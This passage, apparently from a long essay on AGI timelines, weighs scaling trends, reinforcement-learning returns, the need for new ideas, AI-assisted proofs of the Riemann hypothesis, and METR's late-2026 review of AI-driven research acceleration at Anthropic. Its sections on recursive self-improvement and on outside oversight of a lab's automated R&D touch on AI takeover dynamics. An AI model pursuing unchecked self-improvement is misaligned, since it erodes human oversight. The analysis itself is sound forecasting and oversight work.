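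Suppose AGI needs between one and ten billion times today's computing power, and the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the ten tenfold steps in that range. If computing power grows 3.55 times each year, it covers 0.55 of a step annually (log₁₀ 3.55). If it grows 1.4 times each year, it covers only 0.15.

| Period | Steps covered | Chance of AGI in the period | Yearly chance if AGI hasn't arrived |
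|---|---|---|---|
| Four years of fast growth | 2.2 | 22% | 5.5% rising to 6.6% |
| Next four years, at the slower rate | 0.58 | 5.8% | About 1.9% |

The yearly chance of AGI falls by about two-thirds when funding levels off. In a comment under *A Bear Case*, Nesov says this holds only to the extent that scaling contributes to that chance. He adds that greater commercial success would only postpone the slowdown, perhaps to the early 2030s, because each further step in scaling costs exponentially more.

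The calculation shows which years have the highest chance of AGI, but not whether that chance is large. If the plausible range were thirty steps wide, the four fast years would bring only a 7% chance. A bull who argues that AGI is likely by 2030 because scaling slows afterwards hasn't addressed how far away the threshold is. Anyone who accepts the argument should also move their forecast much later if 2030 passes without AGI.

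The drop may be less sudden than the table shows. One commenter under Nesov's post expects progress to trail computing power by two or three years, because developers take time to learn how to use larger systems. Another thinks chip production would keep rising after investment levels off, and estimates the slower growth at 1.56 times a year. Nesov replies that lower profit margins for chipmakers would cut less than three years from the 22.

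### Poor returns from reinforcement learning

Developers may get less improvement from added computing power, even while the supply grows quickly. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared two ways of improving a reasoning model: spending more on reinforcement learning before release, or having the finished model generate longer reasoning for each question.

Ord used a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as much computing power to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the line for training is half as steep, so Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times more computing power. Converting the scores to odds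 gives the same answer. Longer thinking multiplied the odds of success by 16 and more training by about 4, so training would have to increase 100-fold twice to match one 100-fold increase in thinking time.

Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning would match a jump between generations such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times more thinking would produce a similar gain, so by his rule reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold.

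Scaling up reinforcement learning had still been cheap, because companies spent so little on it at first. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with its Grok 4 model and that other companies were close. That would leave longer thinking as the main way to improve models with more computing power, and companies have to pay for it every time someone uses the model.

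Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both parts of this argument. It calls the evidence on reinforcement learning thin because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the chart has only a few points. Better algorithms can also make the line steeper. In one comparison, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the comparison used far less computing power than o1 did.

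Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens (word fragments) to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because the newer model charged more per token, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, but that is still a rate of about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given test score has dropped remarkably fast, but adds that much of the progress on tests came from using more expensive models.

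Falling prices are a good reason to expect high costs to be temporary, but a weaker answer about the frontier, because the first model to reach a new ability can still be extremely expensive. If the first AI able to do expert work cost 100 times as much as the expert, a five- to tenfold yearly fall in price would make their costs equal in two to three years. The high costs in Ord's argument could therefore delay affordable AGI without changing when AGI first becomes possible.

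A higher bill can also mean that the model is doing more work. A company that pays ten times as much for a week's work as for an hour's is paying less per hour of work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of the rise in cost comes from models completing larger tasks, and that most of the recent progress probably didn't depend on unsustainable growth in thinking time.

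### Accepting the laws and denying that scaling is enough

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post by a committed bear, uses Ord's figures to argue that scaling is physically impossible. By its calculation, if companies increased reinforcement learning by as much again as they already have, they would need a million data centers and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. But the calculation assumes the training method stays the same and considers only one of Todd's drivers, so it can't rule out reaching AGI through a combination of larger models, better training and longer thinking.

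A bear can accept that prediction error will fall exactly in line with the scaling laws, that companies will find the money until 2030, and that Ord is too gloomy about reinforcement learning. She can still hold that some expert work depends on an ability that neither predicting text nor solving checkable problems teaches. More computing power would then produce a better predictor and problem-solver that still lacked this ability.

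Bulls answer that predicting text well requires nearly every mental skill, and that training on computer code has made models reason better in ordinary language. Patel thinks a model whose predictions were as accurate as possible could automate most mental work, though he admits that such a model may be unreachable in practice. A bear can agree with him about what the model could do and still expect money and text to run out long before anyone builds it.

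An experiment cited in *Slowdown After 2028* tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. It gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after this training. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the models without reinforcement learning overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training had mostly helped models find answers already within their reach. Epoch AI disagrees about more recent systems, and says reinforcement learning has made possible many METR tasks that the earlier model could not have completed with any amount of extra thinking.

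The newer results are more relevant to AI in late 2026, and they count against the claim that training adds nothing. But a computer scores all of these tasks, so the bear's doubts about judgment remain. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who argues for longer timelines in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, objects that ideas are also an input, and that companies are not scaling them up.

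## The need for new ideas

If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, growth in computing power is a poor guide to when it will arrive. Benson-Tilsen makes this case in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He defended it in 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2029.

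### The argument, premise by premise

In the debate, Benson-Tilsen reasons roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several deep ideas about how minds work.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. Nobody has strong evidence that current AI systems contain most of them.
4. People should therefore be very unsure when the rest will come, and spread their probability over many decades.

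He means ideas as large as probability distributions, universal computation or gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of parameters used in training). He expects many to be needed because evolution required an enormous search to produce the human mind. It tried many variants over a very long time and tested each brain by how well it learned from life. He thinks people have found few comparable ideas and that some can't be found until others are in place. AI companies employ far more researchers than they used to, but most of these researchers extend existing ideas. He therefore rejects Shulman's argument that developers are moving quickly through the resources AGI might need.

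A bull can accept the first two premises and answer that training does the searching. Nobody designed the internal procedures that a language model uses, and a large enough network could contain whatever procedures a mind needs. Benson-Tilsen replies that training may never find the right procedures, even if some possible network contains them. Text is also a poor record of how people think. Mathematicians publish the finished proof but leave out their false starts and the many small judgments they used to decide which to drop. This is a good objection to pretraining but a weaker one to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own false starts and training favours the reasoning that worked.

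To support the third premise, he points out that models did badly on truly novel tasks, needed far more data than people do, and can't do many things that a person with the same knowledge could. He also thinks fluent answers mislead people. A student who talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can almost certainly recognize its structures in a new setting, but a model that talks about it equally well may not be able to. So when a model does something that seemed to need general intelligence, observers should partly conclude that the task needed less of it than they had thought.

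The last step is the weakest, because being unsure doesn't determine how many decades to spread the probability over. Treating all future dates as equally likely had the same problem. Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI at 3–10% in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He admits that these numbers are close to guesswork. He also says he isn't very confident that humanity still lacks some of the needed ideas.

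### From familiar tasks to novel ones

Benson-Tilsen suspects that bulls rely on an unstated step. They observe that AI can do more tasks every year. Some agree that it does worse on truly novel tasks but expect the next few years of research to fix that. He asks what justifies this induction. Repeated success on familiar kinds of tasks is direct evidence about other familiar tasks, but only indirect evidence about novel ones.

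He suggests several premises that bulls might be leaving out. Perhaps AI has been mastering steadily more novel tasks. Perhaps models don't need to be creative, because they can help human researchers find the missing ideas. Or perhaps models are already as creative as people. He wants bulls to choose among these premises, since each needs different evidence.

Benson-Tilsen calls an idea originary if the person who has it worked it out instead of copying it, even if others had it before. A child mostly forms her own concept of a chair and then learns the word for it. He thinks language models get the concept from human writing, and that people who ask whether AGI is close should ask about the ability to form concepts as the child does.

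Demski replied that models are a little creative, citing an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which appeared nowhere in that data. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model had only attached a name to pieces it already had. They also disagreed about BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. The best entries matched GPT-2. Demski concluded that neural networks don't inherently need so much data, while Benson-Tilsen noted that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Both are right, but the result is only mild evidence for either side, because a child of ten understands far more than GPT-2 did.

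### Changes of method and repeated attempts

Demski concedes that a model trained to imitate human writing might stall near that level. But AI companies have changed their methods before when one reached its limits. With ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI added training on people's ratings of answers, which raised the limit from what people can write to what they can recognize as good. In September 2024 it released a reasoning model trained on problems that a computer can grade, so human judgment no longer set the limit on those problems. Those were two large changes in about four years, and Demski sees no reason to expect fewer in the next four.

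Another participant in the discussion compared the debate to whack-a-mole, in which the bear names a shortcoming, the bull proposes a fix, and another shortcoming appears. The participant argued that a bull who expects AGI soon should therefore have a general theory of intelligence that deals with all the shortcomings in advance. Demski answered that this standard applies to safety, where the first failure that people miss could kill everyone, but not to capabilities, because a company that fails to give its model some ability can try again.

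The ability to keep retrying is a convincing reason to think AGI is achievable, but a weaker reason to expect it within five years, because each attempt takes time. Retrying also works best when researchers can tell what is missing. If a test exposes a shortcoming, companies can train models to do better on it. Benson-Tilsen argues that models lack something no one knows how to test for. If so, a company could keep fixing other things indefinitely.

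Demski also suggests that AI might become good enough at AI research to find the missing ideas itself. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this would even double the speed of the research that matters. He argues that most scientists never have the kind of idea he means, and that extra free time wouldn't change that. He gave the companies' current line of work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

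### LeCun, Marcus and the AAAI survey

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is more specific about what is missing. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he again called large language models a dead end in July 2026 and said he had left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. These are systems that learn to predict what will happen around them, including the results of their own actions.

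LeCun supports this by comparing a language model's training data with what a child sees, according to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese news report. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion word fragments, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if her eyes send her brain two megabytes a second, she has taken in about 115 terabytes. The child has received at least as much data as the model, almost none of it text, and has learned how objects behave. But raw bytes are a poor measure, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children born blind also grow up to do expert work, so the missing ingredient can't be visual data as such.

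LeCun returned to the subject in November, after Elon Musk described the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the arrival of superintelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that LeCun asked why, in that case, no car can yet drive itself everywhere, when a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. Critics replied that the 17-year-old has already spent 17 years learning to see and move, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Driving also falls outside the five-year bull case, which concerns mental work. LeCun's point about learning speed is harder to dismiss, because many desk jobs also require people to learn unfamiliar things from a few examples.

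Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks generalize badly beyond their training data and need to be combined with symbolic software, which manipulates explicit rules. A coding agent that runs a program to check its own answer already combines the two to some extent. Marcus can therefore cite some of AI's recent gains as evidence for his view, while bulls see the same gains as a sign that the companies will add whatever is needed.

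The most quoted survey on this question appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society. Of the survey's 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The wording of this statement doesn't support the conclusion that AGI is far away, but people often cite it as evidence for that. It gives no date and doesn't define what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were new at the time, so a respondent may have been thinking mainly of pretraining, though companies had already stopped relying on pretraining alone. The statement also didn't cover how soon new approaches would come, so a researcher could belong to the 76% and still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year,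 as some respondents to the Cybernews poll must have done.

### Why ideas and computing power are hard to separate

Bulls often cite the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He observed that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a particular task. Benson-Tilsen accepts the lesson but argues that ideas still matter, because somebody has to invent the general methods.

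Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared more than 200 results on text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 to study the contribution of better methods. They estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given score about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, close to the threefold gain Todd assumes, though the range allows anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. They found that growth in computing power contributed even more to the improvement in scores.

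In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace those gains to particular inventions. The earlier estimates implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient over the period. When Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models to see how much each had helped, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other published work suggested less than another tenfold gain. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grew with computing power.

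How much of the progress came from ideas depends on the amount of computing power at which it is measured. The transformer is a modest improvement on a small computer but the most important invention of the period on a huge one. Researchers also need computing power to run the experiments that show which ideas work, and an idea that helps only large models will look useless to a researcher who can't afford to train one. Some of the missing ideas may already be in published papers but untried at scale.

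The finding also gives bears some support. If one invention supplied most of the gain, the steady small improvements that bulls count on contribute much less than bulls assume. A total of less than 100-fold over eleven years is at most 1.5-fold a year, about half of Todd's figure. To keep up the threefold rate, researchers would need either to make another invention as important as the transformer or to keep increasing computing power so that the transformer continues to produce gains.

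### How long several ideas would take

A simple model can show how much depends on the number of missing ideas. Suppose researchers must find k ideas one after another, and the wait for each averages m years. Suppose also that an idea is equally likely to turn up in any month, however long people have been looking for it. The number of ideas they find in t years then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = t/m, and the chance that they find all k in time is

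1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

With five years available and an average wait of three years per idea, λ is 1.67. If two ideas are needed, the chance that both arrive in time is 1 − 0.189 × 2.67, or about 50%. The middle column below gives the results for one to five ideas, and the other columns give them for average waits of two and twenty years.

| Missing ideas | Two years each | Three years each | Twenty years each |
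|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 81% | 22% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 46% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 24% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 11% | 3% | under 0.01% |

The changes of method that Demski describes come roughly every two years, while an interval of twenty years fits Benson-Tilsen's own forecast. With three missing ideas and a twenty-year interval, the model gives a 4% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 50% chance within about 53, close to the figures he published. The two men could therefore agree that three ideas are missing and still put the chance of AGI within five years at 46% and 0.2% respectively. The main question between them is whether a change such as training on gradable problems counts as one of the missing ideas. If it does, such ideas now arrive every couple of years. Otherwise, the companies' record of changing methods doesn't help much in estimating how long the missing ideas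 will take.

Nobody knows k, the number of missing ideas, so a forecaster has to average over the possibilities, as Benson-Tilsen's essay does in proposing a mixture of such curves. If k is equally likely to be any number from one to five, and each idea takes three years on average, the chance of AGI within five years is 33%. If the forecaster also gives a 40% chance that nothing is missing, and assumes that AGI would then certainly arrive within five years, the total rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.33, or 60%. A forecaster can therefore think that something is probably missing and still give a high five-year forecast, but only by putting a good deal of weight on few or no ideas being missing.

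The estimates also depend on the assumption that ideas come in sequence. If different groups could look for all five at once, the chance of finding them within five years would be 0.81⁵, or 35%, compared with 3% in sequence. Benson-Tilsen argues that many insights depend on earlier ones. That is plausible for some of them, but he doesn't show that it holds for most. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn an idea into a working system. Including it would lower every figure in the table.

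### Mathematics in 2026 as a test of originality

In 2025, mathematics seemed to support Benson-Tilsen's claim about novelty, but by the end of 2026 AI systems had helped settle some of the most famous open questions in the field. Demski had reported in 2025 that models explained category theory well but made basic mistakes once his questions departed from the textbook. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model usually assumed what it was supposed to prove, and newer models only made the mistake harder to spot.

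In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In August, Anthropic published a paper on the zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, and listed Claude as the author (Claude, 2026). The credits attribute both the argument and its verification to Claude. An employee, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians took responsibility for presenting the result.

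The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on this problem with Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. In September they published a proof that a smooth outside force can make solutions of some fluid equations break down. OpenAI announced the same day that its agents had resolved a version of Navier–Stokes that includes such a force, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

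The agents' originality is hard to judge. OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close. Buckmaster says the agents followed the same route he and Alpöge had been taking with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Some critics allege that OpenAI used unpublished work mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. Many people consider the result credible, but it has no formal recognition yet. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own.

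OpenAI followed on 6 October by releasing manuscripts with hundreds of results. Understanding AI counts 706, while *Quanta Magazine* counts 377 and reports that most of these came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

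One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians who studied the proof found many familiar ideas in it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says people had toyed with these ideas but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

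The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he found with Claude. It starts from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument depends on how many times a function is zero at the same point. Mathematicians can work this out by differentiating the function, which they can't do with a whole number.

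*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's own account, in which he divides the credit between himself and Claude. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and guided the work to the matching situation in the real one. There he and Claude replaced Stepanov's repeated zeros with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

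The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and has no human-readable version. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matches the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. Several independently written programs then checked the proof. Two of them have been proved unable to accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalized version, which Keating considers vastly more important.

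Knowing that the proof's logic is correct hasn't brought any understanding of it. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Alpöge withheld a machine-written explanation that he said ran to more than 250,000 pages, though International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologized for a joke about that figure. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize.

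### How each side reads the proof

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but thinks people have misread it. He argues that Claude could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Claude also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 with methods that had little use elsewhere.

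Marcus's point about guidance is fair for this proof. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Steven Strogatz of Cornell similarly compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The point is less persuasive as a general limit, since most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while language models also write software and answer questions about law. Marcus is more persuasive about checking, because the most impressive results still come from fields where a computer can confirm the answer.

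Bulls draw much larger conclusions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that the proof is intellectually harder than nearly every major human field. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he says that AI has lacked context and specialist knowledge in other fields, but that "raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". He treats difficulty as a single scale, so that anything able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also do easier work given the right information. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR counts against this, because evaluation design is much closer to their own training than most jobs are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, makes the more careful claim that the methods should generalize to anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better.

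Neither side can yet say how original the proof is. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, but his Oxford colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell whether it is a conceptual breakthrough or a vast combination of known techniques. Even if the proof contains a new concept, that concept might be Alpöge's. He describes one of the two ideas in the toy version as already new and shocking.

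If mathematicians find a new concept that came from Claude, that would be direct evidence against Benson-Tilsen's claim that language models don't originate ideas. If they find only known techniques, he could say that the hypothesis needed less originality than everyone had thought. But that answer would weaken the first premise of his argument about AGI, which rests largely on people's sense of which goals require new ideas. Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. If the experts were wrong about a problem they had studied for 167 years, people's sense of what requires new ideas isn't very reliable.

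## AI that speeds up AI research

Demski's suggestion that AI might find the missing ideas itself is part of a larger argument behind the bulls' earliest predicted dates. Better AI speeds up AI research, faster research produces better AI, and the cycle repeats. People call this recursive self-improvement, especially when AI runs the cycle with little or no human help. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research could produce many years of progress in months.

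### When the loop strengthens itself

Each improvement in AI makes research faster, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the gain in speed outweighs the extra work.

Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency takes f times as much research as the one before, and each doubling also makes research go g times faster. Each doubling then takes f/g times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if g is larger than f and slows down if g is smaller.

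The table shows both cases when f = 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year. Both assume that the number of researchers and their computing power stay fixed.

| Speed-up from each doubling (g) | Months for each of the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 33 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | 69 months |
| 1 (AI doesn't help) | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 98 months |

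In the top row, doubling times shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings follow. No real process could continue that way, because a shortage of chips or some physical limit would stop it. In the third row, the loop fades, but AI still saves more than two years over four doublings. A bear who shows that the loop fades therefore rebuts forecasts of an explosion, but not the five-year bull case.

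Measuring f and g directly is hard because companies have so far kept progress going by adding researchers and computing power every year, which hides how much harder the work has become. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham addressed the problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR on a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

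### Labor uplift and the pace of progress

Labor uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the researchers who build it. The pace of progress is how fast AI improves compared with its earlier rate. The pace rises by less than the uplift because research also needs computing power for experiments. Researchers who work ten times as fast on the same chips don't get ten times as many results.

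A common way to model this is

pace = L^a × C^(1−a),

where L is labor uplift, C is any extra growth in computing power beyond the old trend, and a is the weight of labor. If labor and computing power matter equally and computing power stays on trend, the pace is the square root of L. A 1.7-fold pace then requires a labor uplift of 1.7², or about 2.9. It requires 5.9 if labor's weight is only 0.3, and 2.1 if its weight is 0.7. This is why Lifland and colleagues insist that a 1.7-fold pace is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

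Under the formula, a self-reinforcing loop is also harder to achieve. If f is 1.5 and the weights are equal, each doubling of AI's efficiency would have to multiply researchers' output by 1.5², or 2.25, to keep progress from slowing.

People who report huge productivity gains are describing labor uplift. Anthropic employees reported the twelvefold gain with the company's most capable internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With equal weights, a twelvefold uplift would give a pace of √12, or about 3.5 times normal, which is above anything METR considers likely. Either the employees overestimated their gains several-fold or labor has much less than half the weight. Timing may also explain some of the gap, since a model that finishes training in October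 is partly the product of research done months earlier with weaker tools.

There are good reasons to distrust the employees' figures. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research showing that people judge such things badly.

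Counts of code are more objective, but they don't measure how useful the code is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in a July note that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. In one simple model, the uplift is 8^s, where s is the weight of coding in a researcher's work. The uplift is 2 if s is a third and about 2.8 if s is a half. These estimates assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which Anthropic doubts.

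### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders had almost no way to check these claims until METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included interviews with about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

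METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. According to long extracts on thezvi, Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training methods had become, staff surveys, and figures for its training compute, headcount, and spending on running AI agents. It kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases withheld information METR had asked for.

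METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success. METR's staff said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The public evidence for this comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the old rate.

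That interval covers the noise in one method of analysis, and the choice of method matters at least as much. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR handles the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth and weaken the finding. Or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals', which wouldn't weaken the finding.

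Unreleased models also affect the result. As thezvi points out, a skeptic looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate was about the same before and after it. Anthropic had since finished training three more models, one in July and two by October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier to 1.9, and made a single jump a much poorer explanation.

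METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and doesn't yet do research on its own. Bot Mutiny adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

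METR looked for bottlenecks that would block further progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, new methods or computing power for experiments, and found no strong evidence of any. But its staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more detail, so they put little confidence in this part of the assessment.

These results surprised METR, which had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German copy of METR's text, includes METR's list of ways it might be wrong. The true speed-up could be larger, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated practical effects. It could be smaller, because AECI concentrates on work that a computer can check and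 Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but not its key intermediate measurements, its estimates of progress in training methods, or its detailed analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't reconstruct the 80% guess, on which much of the argument about feedback depends. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and METR's team still disagrees about it.

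### Anthropic's response and its critics

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

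Anthropic had earlier given a more modest account in public than in private. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

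The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little for forecasting, but it could matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the review, thinks Anthropic has by now also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

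Critics object mostly to what METR couldn't publish. Mother Jones quotes a skeptic of the intelligence explosion who thinks the public version "is missing too much", and Cotra herself wants far more concrete evidence in the debate. Others doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of METR's researchers, who turned it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the researcher's work, and it has since tightened its rules. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

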